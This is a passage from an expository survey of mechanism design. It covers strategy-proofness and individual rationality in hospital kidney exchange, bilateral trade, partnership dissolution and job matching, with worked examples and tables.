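2. Rule out swaps between different hospitals in the same group.
3. Consider only matchings that make as many internal swaps as possible at every hospital.
4. Choose the largest of these, using a fixed order of hospitals to break ties.

The third step makes the mechanism individually rational but doesn't by itself make it strategy-proof. Ashlagi and colleagues describe three hospitals, one of which can gain by hiding two pairs if the mechanism skips the grouping. Changing one hospital's report sets off a chain of changes in which new swaps alternate with the old ones they replace. With two groups, any chain that leaves the hospital through a new swap and returns must return through an old one, so the hospital gains one outside match and loses another.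 With three hospitals and no groups, a chain can pass through all three and give the first hospital a new match at both ends.

Mix and Match guarantees at least half of the largest matching on average. Each internal swap it requires displaces at most two swaps between hospitals, and the grouping would have ruled out each of those half the time anyway. In 2011, Caragiannis and colleagues found a strategy-proof lottery for two hospitals that guarantees two thirds. The gap between two thirds and 7/8 was still open when Ashlagi and colleagues wrote.

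They also simulated Mix and Match with realistic blood and tissue types, averaging over 400 random pools. The figures are numbers of patients matched.

| Hospitals and pairs at each | Largest matching | Mix and Match | Hospitals match internally first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with 100 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 85.8 |
| 4 with 100 | 201.6 | 180.5 | 183.5 |
| 10 with 30 | 146.1 | 124.9 | 133.6 |
| 20 with 20 | 201.7 | 173.2 | 185.1 |

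Mix and Match is meant to stop hospitals from matching their patients internally first. With two hospitals, it produces more transplants than internal matching would, but with more than two it produces fewer. Ashlagi and colleagues warn against concluding that strategy-proofness is harmful, because matching internally first isn't an equilibrium and hospitals might behave differently. Mix and Match also groups hospitals by coin toss, which would be hard to defend to a surgeon whose patient misses a transplant as a result.

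Dropping the groups gives a mechanism called Max-IR, which comes within about 5% of the largest matching. It falls short only because it requires internal swaps, while individual rationality requires only the same number of transplants as those swaps would provide. Hospitals can still gain by hiding pairs, but less often than when the clearinghouse picks the largest matching. With ten hospitals of 30 pairs each, a hospital would gain by withholding its internal matches in 22% of cases under Max-IR, compared with 72% under the largest matching.

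### If chance decides which hospital a patient attends

Lakeside lost in the first example because it happened to have exactly the three pairs in the middle. Blum and colleagues ask how likely such bad luck is. They allow any pattern of compatibility, including the sparse ones that Ashlagi and Roth's model excludes, and instead assume that each pair independently belongs to hospital i with probability pᵢ.

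If each pair in the example is equally likely to go to either hospital, each hospital expects three of the six transplants in the largest matching. A hospital has all three pairs in a given three-way exchange with probability 1/8, so working alone it expects at most 3 × 3 × 1/8, or about 1.1 transplants.

The general argument is short when 1/pᵢ is a whole number. Imagine that there are 1/pᵢ hospitals, all with the same chance of getting each pair. They all expect the same number of internal matches, and together they can't match more patients than the largest matching does. Each therefore expects to match at most a fraction pᵢ of that number internally, and pᵢ is also its expected share of the largest matching. Blum and colleagues then show that both numbers are usually close to their averages. With high probability, no hospital falls short of its outside option by more than a constant times

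√(M ln(h/δ)),

where M is the number of patients in the largest matching, h is the number of hospitals and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For two-way swaps, it is enough that no hospital has more than an even chance of getting each pair.

For exchanges of realistic size, this result is too weak to support Blum and colleagues' conclusion that hospitals needn't worry about joining exchanges as they already operate. With ten equal hospitals, three-way exchanges and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof allow a shortfall larger than a hospital's entire expected share until the largest matching covers about 33,000 patients. Typical shortfalls may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

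An organiser can remove the remaining risk by computing the largest matching and letting any hospital withdraw if it would do better alone. If all hospitals are equally likely to get each pair, the loss again grows only in proportion to √M, apart from the factors that depend on h and δ. Blum and colleagues say that their approach doesn't seem to extend to hospitals that hide only some of their pairs.

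### What American hospitals do

In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) matched records of every kidney transplant in the United States from January 2008 to early December 2014 with records from the three largest exchange platforms. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and without any of the three platforms.

Many of these internal exchanges were wasteful. Hospitals working alone gave 22.8% of their type O kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform. About half of these transplants at the registry went to highly sensitised patients, who may have had no other chance of a transplant, but almost none at the hospitals did. If the hospitals had used type O donors as efficiently as the registry did, there would have been about 250 more transplants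 over the seven years.

That figure includes only one visible kind of waste. Agarwal and colleagues also simulated the registry's operations to estimate how many transplants a platform can produce from a given flow of patients and donors. They concluded that moving all exchanges to platforms of an efficient size would add at least 200 transplants a year, and probably closer to 500, to the total of about 800 at the time.

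The platforms' rules give hospitals a reason not to submit their pairs. A hospital with two A–O pairs can often arrange a swap between them internally, for two transplants. At the registry, each pair had about an 80% chance of a match, so a hospital that submitted both could expect only about 1.6 transplants. Yet the two pairs together would have let the registry carry out almost three more transplants.

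Larger hospitals can arrange more exchanges internally, and among hospitals that used the registry, the larger ones arranged more of their exchanges outside it. But small hospitals were the least likely to use the registry at all. About 30% of hospitals with 50 transplants a year took part, compared with about 80% of those with 250. A hospital that wanted only to maximise its own patients' transplants would at least have sent the registry the pairs it couldn't match.

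Agarwal and colleagues suggest that cost is part of the reason. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for tests and staff. These sums are tiny compared with the $1.1 million they estimate a transplant is worth to society, but not compared with a hospital's profit. If a hospital makes $50,000 from a transplant and reporting a pair costs it $10,000, it needs an extra 0.2 expected transplants per pair to break even. A guarantee that counts only transplants would set the hospital's reservation utility too low, so some hospitals would still stay out.

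Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a law requiring hospitals to report every pair would work, because a hospital could comply and then reject every outside match, for example by setting the acceptable travel distance to zero. They suggest that a platform might instead require hospitals to take part fully or not at all. If it could enforce that rule, hospitals could no longer withhold only their easy-to-match pairs, and the main remaining requirement would be individual rationality.

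### Credits for easy pairs

A platform can also reward hospitals over time. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a hospital earn points for each pair it reports, equal to the number of additional transplants the pair makes possible. The hospital would lose one point for each transplant its patients receive. The platform would choose the best matching that kept every hospital's balance above a set minimum.

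In a simplified model with only blood types A and O, an A–O pair earns two points because it allows an O–A pair to be matched as well. A–A and O–O pairs earn one, and O–A pairs earn none. A hospital earns at least as many points as the number of transplants it could arrange internally. This is because every O patient needs an O donor, so any internal exchange includes at least as many A–O pairs as O–A pairs. Two A–O pairs, for example, would earn four points, while swapping them internally would produce two transplants.

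The drawback is that a hospital with only O–A pairs earns nothing, so a type O patient's chances could depend on whether the hospital also treats patients who bring type O donors.

*Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism* (Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues, 2015) bases credits on the number of pairs a hospital reports instead of their type. A hospital that expects k pairs per period gains 4k credits for each pair it reports above that number and loses 4k for each pair below it. The clearinghouse always chooses one of the largest matchings and uses credits only to break ties, taking the hospitals in random order. A hospital whose balance isn't negative gets the tied matching that is best for it, and loses one credit for each match more than it would get in its worst one. A hospital with a negative balance gets its worst tied matching, and gains one credit for each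 match fewer than it would get in its best one.

The model limits a hospital to 2k pairs per period, so hiding a pair can gain it at most 2k − 1 matches. Hiding the pair also leaves the hospital with 4k fewer credits than if it had reported the pair. Whenever that difference changes how the clearinghouse breaks a tie, a hospital that reported the pair loses one credit for each extra match it gets, while a hospital that hid the pair gains one credit for each match it misses. Each of these matches therefore narrows the gap by two credits. By the time the gap closes, reporting the pair has gained the hospital 2k matches, at least one more than it could have gained by hiding the pair.

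This avoids the 2007 impossibility result, which concerns a single round of matching. The mechanism is strategy-proof and always produces the largest matching, but it is individually rational only in the long run, and a hospital may do worse in some periods than it would have alone. In a second version, the clearinghouse also guarantees each hospital its internal number in every period. The two versions performed similarly in simulations with data from the national American programme, and both produced more transplants than when hospitals withheld pairs.

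The proof assumes that a pair not matched in the current period is lost, so a hospital can't save it for later, but real patients often wait for months. The clearinghouse must also know how many pairs to expect from each hospital. Agarwal and colleagues object that these credits ignore differences between pairs, since a hospital earns as much credit for an O–A pair as for an A–O pair.

### Exchange between countries

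A national programme that joins an international exchange is in much the same position as a hospital, since it can fall back on matching patients at home. But an international exchange has fewer, larger participants, which affects how well the theorems apply.

Ashlagi and Roth's result requires many small participants. In their model, a participant with a large enough pool can match almost as many patients alone as in a joint exchange, so individual rationality is easy to satisfy but merging adds little. The gain may be larger for highly sensitised patients, whom the model represents poorly. Blum and colleagues' result can fail if one participant has more than half of the patient-donor pairs, as a large country might in a partnership with a small one.

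Mix and Match performs best with two participants, and Ashlagi and colleagues consider their simulations of that case particularly relevant to mergers between exchange programmes. With 200 pairs on each side and only two-way swaps, the largest joint matching included 200.5 patients on average. When each side matched its own patients first and pooled the rest, the average fell to 189.0. Mix and Match averaged 194.7, recovering about half of the difference without giving either side a reason to hide a pair.

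## Does money make the guarantee easier to keep?

Kidney exchanges can reward hospitals only with credits. Where payments are allowed, an organiser can choose the assignment with the highest total value and have the people who gain from it compensate anyone left worse off than under their outside option.

In the earlier example with two courses, student A got the first course in the allocation with the highest total value. Compared with a coin toss, A gained 4.5 points and student B lost half a point. If A pays B anything between 0.5 and 4.5, both do at least as well as under the coin toss.

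An organiser who knows everyone's values can always find such payments when the outside option is a uniform draw, because the draw's total value is the average over all the matchings and the best matching is worth at least that much. But the organiser usually has to ask people for their values, and B has a reason to exaggerate how much she prefers the first course, since that increases the compensation she is due. To make honesty worthwhile, a mechanism has to let people keep some of the gains, and these amounts can add up to more than the total gains from the assignment.

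### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed this for a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may value it more. They assume that:

- the two values are independent, and each person knows only their own;
- each value can fall anywhere in an interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap;
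- both people are risk neutral, and their utility is the value of the object, if they have it, plus their money;
- nobody else contributes money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can all at once make the trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher, make honesty each person's best choice when the other is honest, and be interim individually rational. The theorem covers haggling as well as formal mechanisms. If a way of haggling had all three properties, a broker could get the same result by asking both people for their values and bargaining for them.

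Suppose both values are uniform on [0, 1] and the two people trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v. If her value is 0.61, she could report 0.60. She would pay what a buyer with value 0.60 pays and get the object just as often, 60% of the time, but it would be worth 0.01 more to her. Honesty must therefore give her at least 0.006 more than it gives the other buyer. Adding up such steps from zero, a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least

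∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2.

This averages 1/6 over all the buyer's possible values. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average, so together they need 1/3. But efficient trade creates only 1/6, since they trade half the time and their values then differ by 1/3 on average. Someone else has to supply the missing 1/6.

In general, the smallest sufficient subsidy is the integral over t of the chance that the buyer's value is above t times the chance that the seller's value is below t. Here that is ∫₀¹ (1 − t)t dt = 1/6.

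Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades won't happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best mechanism for this example allows trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Both people name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of their prices. In equilibrium, a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52, the buyer offers 0.48, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

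The impossibility depends on the assumptions. If the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is fully efficient. No values lie between 1 and 3, so this price never blocks a worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is simply value plus money and assume the object is a normal good, meaning that people will pay more for it when they are richer. They show that efficient trade is possible if people's utility doesn't depend too strongly on their private information.

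It also matters when people can withdraw. If both had to commit before learning their own values, the organiser could cover the missing 1/6 by charging each an entry fee of 1/12. Each would still expect to gain 1/12. But a buyer who then learned that her value was below about 0.41 would expect to lose and want to back out.

### Owners of equal shares

The seller in this example owns the whole object, so keeping it is a strong outside option. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) considered partners who each own a share of an asset and want one of them to own all of it. Their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a partner who refuses to take part keeps their share. If the shares are equal, there is a mechanism that always gives the asset to the partner who values it most, balances the budget, and has an equilibrium in which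 everyone reports honestly and is willing to take part. No mechanism can meet all these conditions if one person owns the whole asset.

Shared ownership helps because the partners don't know in advance who will buy and who will sell. A buyer wants to understate how much she values the asset, and a seller wants to overstate it. A half-owner who overstates may have to buy at a high price, and one who understates may have to sell at a low one.

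With two partners and uniform values, the calculation is similar to the one for a buyer and seller. A partner with share r and value v gets the asset with probability v, so an increase in v raises her gain from taking part at the rate v − r. Her gain is smallest when v = r, where she expects on average neither to buy nor to sell. At any other value, she must gain at least (v − r)²/2. Averaged over v and added up for both partners, these gains come to

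1/12 + (r − 1/2)².

Giving the asset to the partner who values it more creates 1/6 on average, whatever the shares are.

| Larger share | Gains the partners need | Gains available | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 70% | 0.123 | 0.167 | 0.043 |
| 79% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.243 | 0.167 | −0.077 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.167 | −0.167 |

The last row covers a buyer and a seller. Cramton and colleagues find that the largest share that still allows efficiency rises to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

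Equal partners can use a simple auction in which the highest bidder gets the asset and pays each of the others an equal share of the bid. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and each one's value for it is uniformly distributed between £0 and £600,000. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of her value. If their values are £540,000 and £300,000, they bid £360,000 and £200,000, and the winner pays her sister half of the winning bid, £180,000. The loser gets £180,000 for a half that was worth £150,000 to her. The winner's net gain is £360,000, which is more than the £270,000 her half was worth to her.

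This auction ignores who owns what, so with two partners it fails if one owns more than 57.7%. If the larger share is at most 79%, the organiser can keep its owner willing to take part by using a different auction with a fixed payment before the bidding. But calculating that payment requires knowing the distribution of values, and the model assumes that everyone can afford what they have to pay. It therefore doesn't cover a sister who values the house highly but can't raise the £180,000 to buy it.

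Cramton and colleagues' original example was a lottery that the American communications regulator proposed for mobile telephone licences. Each of n applicants had a 1/n chance of winning, equivalent to owning an equal share, so they could form a cartel before the draw and hold the auction among themselves. After the draw, full efficiency would no longer be possible because the winner would be a sole owner. Housemates who want the same room and consider the others interchangeable are likewise equal partners in that room. With money, they can assign it efficiently without leaving anyone worse off than under the uniform draw, although honesty is best only when the others are honest too.

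Whether a partnership can be dissolved efficiently depends on the procedure as well as the shares. Many two-person partnerships have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The first partner generally doesn't name her true value, so if the other partner's value lies between that price and her own, the asset goes to the partner who values it less. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) shows that if an organiser can't mediate directly between the partners and must let one of them deal with the other, no partnership can be dissolved efficiently, whatever the shares.

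### When hiring makes a firm lose money

Bikhchandani and Mishra (2026), in *Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints*, study a job market where a firm can hire several workers and each worker takes at most one job. They assume that everyone knows what each group of workers is worth to each firm, but only the workers know how much they would dislike each job.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the matching with the highest total value according to the reports. It pays each worker their reported cost of doing the job plus the amount that their presence adds to that total. Reporting honestly is then each worker's best choice whatever the others report, and no worker loses by taking part. No other mechanism in this setting is both efficient and strategy-proof.

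With one firm and one worker, the salary equals the whole value of the work. The firm breaks even, so efficiency needs no subsidy. This is possible because only the worker has private information, so only the worker has to keep a share of the gains.

With two workers, the firm can lose money. Suppose a job is worth 10 to the firm if it hires both workers and nothing if it hires only one. The workers' costs are 2 and 3, so hiring both creates a surplus of 5. Losing either worker would eliminate the whole surplus, so each worker is paid their cost plus 5. The salaries are 7 and 8, and the firm pays 15 for work worth 10.

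Bikhchandani and Mishra prove that VCG is individually rational for firms exactly when every firm's values satisfy weak substitutes. This means that for every group of workers S,

u(S) ≥ the sum over each worker w in S of [u(S) − u(S without w)].

The firm in the example violates the condition because it would lose 10 without either worker, and those two losses add up to 20, which is more than the 10 the pair is worth. The condition is sufficient because a worker never adds more to the whole market than to the firm that hires them. Each salary is therefore at most what the firm would lose without that worker, and under weak substitutes those losses add up to no more than the value of the group.

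A firm that doesn't lose money overall may still gain by firing some of its workers. Suppose one or two workers are worth 2 in total to a firm, three are worth 3, and all three would work for free. VCG assigns all three to the firm at a salary of 1 each, so the firm breaks even. If it fired two of them, it would make a profit of 1. Bikhchandani and Mishra call a mechanism strongly individually rational if no firm could gain by firing some of its workers at the salaries the mechanism sets. VCG has this property exactly when every firm's values are submodular, meaning that a worker never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. The firm in the example violates this condition because the second worker adds nothing and the third adds 1.

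Even submodularity doesn't prevent firms from poaching each other's workers. Preventing poaching requires gross substitutes, a stricter condition under which a firm never drops a worker because another worker's salary has risen. Bikhchandani and Mishra argue that poaching matters less within a single organisation. The head of a school district can stop one school from taking another's teachers, but each school still has to balance its budget.

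### How much trade survives without a subsidy

When both sides have private information, full efficiency is usually impossible. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, June 2026) establishes how much can be lost with one buyer and one seller. For every pair of distributions, some mechanism that is individually rational, makes honesty an equilibrium and balances its budget secures at least half of the gains from fully efficient trade. No higher fraction holds for every pair. Previously, the worst case was known only to lie between 31.7% and 73.6%.

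The loss is much smaller when values are uniform:

| Mechanism | When they trade | Expected gains | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 0.167 | Buyer's value is higher | 0.167 | 100% |
| Best without a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 0.141 | 84% |
| A coin toss decides who makes a final offer | The other person accepts | 0.125 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Both accept the price | 0.125 | 75% |

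In the examples that come close to losing half, the buyer's value is usually tiny but occasionally very high, and the chance that it exceeds a given level falls almost in inverse proportion to that level. The seller's value is the mirror image, usually high and occasionally very low. The few pairs with the most to gain from trading could then profit most by pretending to have ordinary values.

An advantage of a fixed price is that honesty is best whatever the other person does. Hagerty and Rogerson proved in 1987 that only fixed prices, or lotteries over them, combine this stronger property with individual rationality and a balanced budget. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) reports that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

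*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-half guarantee to markets with many buyers and sellers, each trading at most one item. The organiser can restrict who trades with whom, as long as any allowed set of trades is still allowed after some of them are cancelled. Each buyer is assumed to value every seller's item equally. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) drops the equal-value assumption, so the guarantee also covers people who value different houses differently and can have only one.

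The half refers to expected total gains. Individual rationality guarantees only that no one expects to lose, so one person may gain nothing while others take all the gains. The organiser also has to know the distributions of values to choose the best mechanism. Simpler rules have weaker guarantees. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 result that letting a randomly chosen side make the offers secures at least 1/e (about 37%) of the gains, and that this is the most the rule can guarantee in matching markets.

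### What full efficiency costs

An outside sponsor can raise the guarantee. Bei and colleagues calculate, for a given subsidy, the largest fraction of the gains that an organiser can guarantee in every market. The table gives the subsidy as a share of the gains under efficient trade.

| Subsidy | Guaranteed share of gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 56.6% |
| 5% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 94.9% |
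| 100% | 100% |

The first 1% of subsidy raises the guarantee by more than six percentage points. These figures are for worst cases, but a market that already works fairly well gains less. In the uniform example, a 10% subsidy raises the share from 84% to about 89%.

A subsidy equal to the gains from trade is always enough to run VCG. Each person's payoff is at most the gain from the trade they take part in, and every trade has two sides, so the payoffs add up to at most twice the total gains. The trades themselves supply the gains once, so the sponsor never needs to add more than that amount again. No smaller percentage works in every market, because with one buyer and one seller, VCG charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value, which makes the subsidy exactly the gain from trade.

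A sponsor also has to plan for bad cases. With uniform values, VCG costs 1/6 on average, but it costs 1 if the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 0. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, keep the average the same and reduce the maximum to 1/4. Their competitive pivot mechanism starts from the VCG payments and adjusts them using 1/2, the price that would clear a large market with these values:

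1. The buyer also pays what the seller would have gained by selling at 1/2, if that is positive.
2. The seller also pays what the buyer would have gained by buying at 1/2, if that is positive.
3. Each gets back 1/8, which is the average of these charges.

Neither person's own report affects their extra charge, so honesty remains the best choice. The sponsor's costs compare as follows, with a negative number meaning a profit:

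| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Trade | Cost under VCG | Cost under competitive pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 0 | −0.05 |

Le and colleagues prove that no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism with interim individual rationality has a lower maximum. But getting the maximum below VCG's weakens the guarantee to the traders. In the last row, the buyer pays 0.175 and gets nothing. She was willing to take part when she knew only her own value, but she would have refused if she had known the seller's. Under VCG, no trader loses by taking part, whatever the two values are.

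In larger markets, the subsidy needed for efficiency is smaller relative to the gains from trade. With uniform values and equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the average subsidy approaches 1/4 as the market grows, while the gains grow in proportion to the number of traders. With 100 people on each side, the gains are about 25, so the subsidy is about 1% of them. Even without a subsidy, a mechanism can secure 99.31% of the gains with six traders on each side, according to a finding by Gresik and Satterthwaite that Cramton and colleagues cite. But size helps only if people have a choice of trading partners. If each buyer can deal with just one seller, a large market is a collection of separate pairs, and each pair has the same problem as before.
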